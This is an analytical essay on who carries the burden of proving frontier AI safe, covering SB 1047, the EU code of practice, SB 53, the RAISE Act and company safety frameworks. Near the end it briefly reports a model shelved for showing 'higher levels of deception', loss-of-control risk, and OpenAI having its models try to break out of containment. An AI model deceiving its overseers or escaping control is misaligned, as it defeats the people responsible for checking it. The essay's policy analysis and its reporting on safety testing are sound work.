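Legislators weakened the duty in stages. In a later draft, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name for its effect. It also replaced the duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with a duty to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none. An Assembly committee then proposed adding outside audits and removing the exemption, so that all developers of covered models would follow the same rules whether or not they could show that their model was harmless.

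The version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* that the California Legislature passed in late August 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and still prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But if a developer and the attorney general disagreed about the risk, the attorney general would have had to sue and, as the party asking for relief, would normally have carried the burden of persuasion.

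The attorney general would also have had trouble suing in time. The developer would have had to publish its safety protocol before training, but could have submitted its assessment of the finished model up to 30 days after release. From 2026, auditors would have reported each year on whether the company had complied, but it would not have needed their approval to release a model.

A court could have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of other companies that made similar models when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This would have rewarded a company for being more careful than its rivals, but if the whole industry was careless, an average protocol would have looked reasonable. The fines were also modest: for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, though a court could also have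 awarded damages.

In his *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary on the final bill, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". He was reassuring readers who feared that the bill would require the impossible, but the change he described was a loss for anyone who wanted the burden of proof on developers.

### Why the scientists supported it anyway

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the people behind the earlier calls, campaigned for the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it would not require a company to get a licence or a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model, and that it relied on companies to assess their own risks.

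Bengio and Russell had asked for nearly all of these things in the US Senate a year earlier, so the list gives a fair idea of how far they were willing to compromise. They wrote on 7 August, before the legislature settled on a standard of reasonable care. Bengio (2024) defended the bill again in Fortune on 15 August, calling it a "light touch and measured first step" and disagreeing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed it. A press release from Wiener's office about the veto, published by the California Senate, still listed Bengio and Hinton as supporters.

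The professors argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind accepting responsibility for reducing them. But companies would have reason to object even if the risks were fictional, because they would still have to pay for protocols, audits and lawyers, and a court could make a mistake. The professors repeated Bengio's earlier answer about start-ups, that the rules would cover only the largest models.

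The same people had a slight influence on the Assembly committee's analysis, which praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Those words come from *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, a June 2024 letter by current and former employees of AI companies that Bengio, Hinton and Russell had endorsed. But the letter asked for whistleblower protection and did not mention the burden of proof.

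### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law about large models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it was doing something harmless.

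The first objection is reasonable, but it supports covering more models, and the veto left none covered. The second is weaker against the final version, which concerned only critical harms. A developer whose model could not cause such harm would still have had paperwork, but would have had little difficulty showing that its precautions were reasonable.

Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he wanted any solution to follow from an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety". If a risk must be demonstrable before the state regulates it, the burden of proof falls on the people who want the rule. The *Science* paper had argued four months earlier that developers should carry that burden. Newsom did not mention the paper, and he may not have been thinking about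 the burden of proof.

### Laws and promises of 2025 and 2026

The European Union came closer than California to asking for proof. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company defines in advance which risks it will accept, with safety margins, and may go on developing or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally have sent the EU's AI Office a report justifying this finding and describing the conditions in which the justification would fail.

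A company that follows the chapter writes something close to a safety case, but does not need the AI Office to approve it before releasing a model. The Commission can later demand changes, impose fines or restrict the model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act requires a company that does not sign to demonstrate another adequate way of complying. Bengio, who helped write the calls, was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter, though this does not establish that its wording came from the calls.

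California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. No company has to show that a model is safe. A company could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, however strict, but it could comply by following a weak one.

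An Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, that waiting for stronger evidence of danger could leave society unprepared, while acting early could prove unnecessary. The legislators responded to that dilemma by collecting more evidence, but the duty to report incidents is narrow. Under the definitions in another Assembly analysis, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would not have counted under the loss-of-control heading.

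In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. The law still requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

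The American federal government preferred voluntary measures. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. He had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 September he and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could give the public better evidence, but no court can enforce the accord, and it does not make release depend on the auditor's findings.

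| Measure | What the developer must show or do | When | Who decides whether it is enough | If it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Keep risks below its own thresholds | Before further development or deployment, once a model reaches a threshold | The developer | It promises not to go ahead |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Before training, and again after it | The developer, under penalty of perjury | Stricter safeguards; no training or release at unreasonable risk |
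| SB 1047, August 2024 | Take reasonable care | Before training, before release and afterwards | A court, if the state sues | Fines, damages or a court order |
| EU code | Justify its finding that systemic risks are acceptable | During development and before sale | The developer; later the Commission | No sale; later fines or restrictions |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | At release and while in business | A court, if the state sues over a breach | A fine |
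| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | From 2027 | The state | A fine |
| White House accord | Have controls, an auditor and a board committee | No set stage | The developer | Nothing enforceable |

The table leaves out China, where since 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before offering many chatbots to the public. This is closer to requiring permission than anything in the American laws. But the Chinese tests mostly concern forbidden content, so a company can pass them without showing that its model cannot help with a cyberattack.

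Developers distinguish between what the law requires and what they do voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with the Californian and European rules. It covers models deployed outside the company and, "in some cases", those used inside it. OpenAI wrote that its older Preparedness Framework included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". A company can drop such practices without breaking the law.

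### "Cannot rule out"

The companies took up part of the burden of proof in deciding which safeguards a model needed. Under Anthropic's first policy, stricter rules applied only after testers found a warning sign. In October 2024, the company changed the policy so that if it could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make such weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier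 model. It therefore applied its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous biology questions.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company's threshold for "High" capability was that a system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system met this threshold.

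Both companies shifted the burden of proof in a way the first if-then commitments had not. A calculation shows why they might have been willing to. Suppose ten models have inconclusive test results and one of them is dangerous. If the company waits for proof of danger, it releases the dangerous model without filters. If it adds filters to all ten at $5 million each, it spends $50 million, including $45 million on the nine harmless models. The filters are worth it if they prevent more than $50 million in harm from the dangerous one.

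If the company had to keep all ten models off the market, and each of the nine harmless ones would have earned $1 billion, the same caution would cost it $9 billion. That may be why companies have mostly used "cannot rule out" to decide which safeguards a model gets, and seldom to decide whether to release it. Under the first draft of SB 1047, too, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to accept more safeguards but could usually continue. By 2025, two leading companies were voluntarily doing something like what legislators had removed from the bill a year before.

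OpenAI followed the same practice at a higher level of danger with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cyberattacks, the top level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September. OpenAI had therefore restricted the model for more than three weeks before it had a firm finding, which a rule that applied only after such a finding would not have required.

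OpenAI nevertheless began rolling out Astra on 3 September, with safeguards against requests for advanced cyberattacks, and reserved its full capabilities for a small group of testers. The release depended on whether those safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI again made that judgment itself. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), serious cases went to Anthropic's board and trust, to internal councils at Google DeepMind, and to an advisory group and board committee at OpenAI. These bodies may be conscientious, but each belongs to a company that wants to sell the model.

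### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic set a consequence for not meeting the burden of proof. It promised to pause training if a model needed protections that the company did not yet have. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

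A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while an equally capable but less careful rival continues, the world may be hardly any safer, and the rival gains customers and influence.

But companies are least likely to have a significant lead when competition is close, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners, so the new condition makes the promise weakest when the public most needs it. Miotti and Wasil had complained in 2023 that fear of a reckless competitor could release a company from its policy, and their complaint now applied much more strongly to Anthropic.

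The change also shows how little SB 53 does to hold a company to a voluntary promise. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply, and a regulator can punish a developer that doesn't. But the regulator can't stop the developer from weakening that framework, as long as the developer gives its reasons.

### OpenAI asks for safety cases

OpenAI made a stronger statement after the attack on Hugging Face, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company had paused some training of this kind that summer. The Venice signatories had suggested two years earlier that independent experts might have to approve a safety case before further training, but OpenAI's guidelines refer to the company's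 own recent experience.

OpenAI would require documentation that would only "ideally" amount to a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". It explained that AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of ability, so their safety cases could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. It did not say who should impose the requirement, and a company that imposes one on its own staff can also withdraw it.

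The reviewers would be senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several vetoes help only if the reviewers look for different things. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they judge independently, all three miss it with probability 0.4^3, or about 6%. If they all rely on the same summary from the same team, that probability could be close to 40%.

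The managers who run the training would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI hoped that this would make training teams push for safety. It might, if the company rewards managers who stop a run, but those managers probably also have targets for finishing it.

One of the guidelines puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue a training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, and nobody has to prove first that the alert was justified. The rule is narrow, since a person might acknowledge an alert without understanding it.

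OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's intentions, and had shown "higher levels of deception". The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can affect what it sells. But it is not an example of a developer having to prove its model safe, because the tests had found a problem, and a company that presumed its models safe until somebody found a problem should have made the same decision.

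Some people in the industry wanted more outside oversight. PYMNTS reported in the same article that 22 scientists and other experts had called on policymakers to place auditors in frontier companies and set "concrete safety requirements". They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Pachocki holds the kind of post that would carry a veto under OpenAI's guidelines, so his signature suggests he did not think internal review was enough.

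OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described safety cases as something the company had introduced. It said that a model now needed a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to release. OpenAI trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contained them. The post says that an internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. It names no regulator or outside auditor that OpenAI must convince before it continues training.
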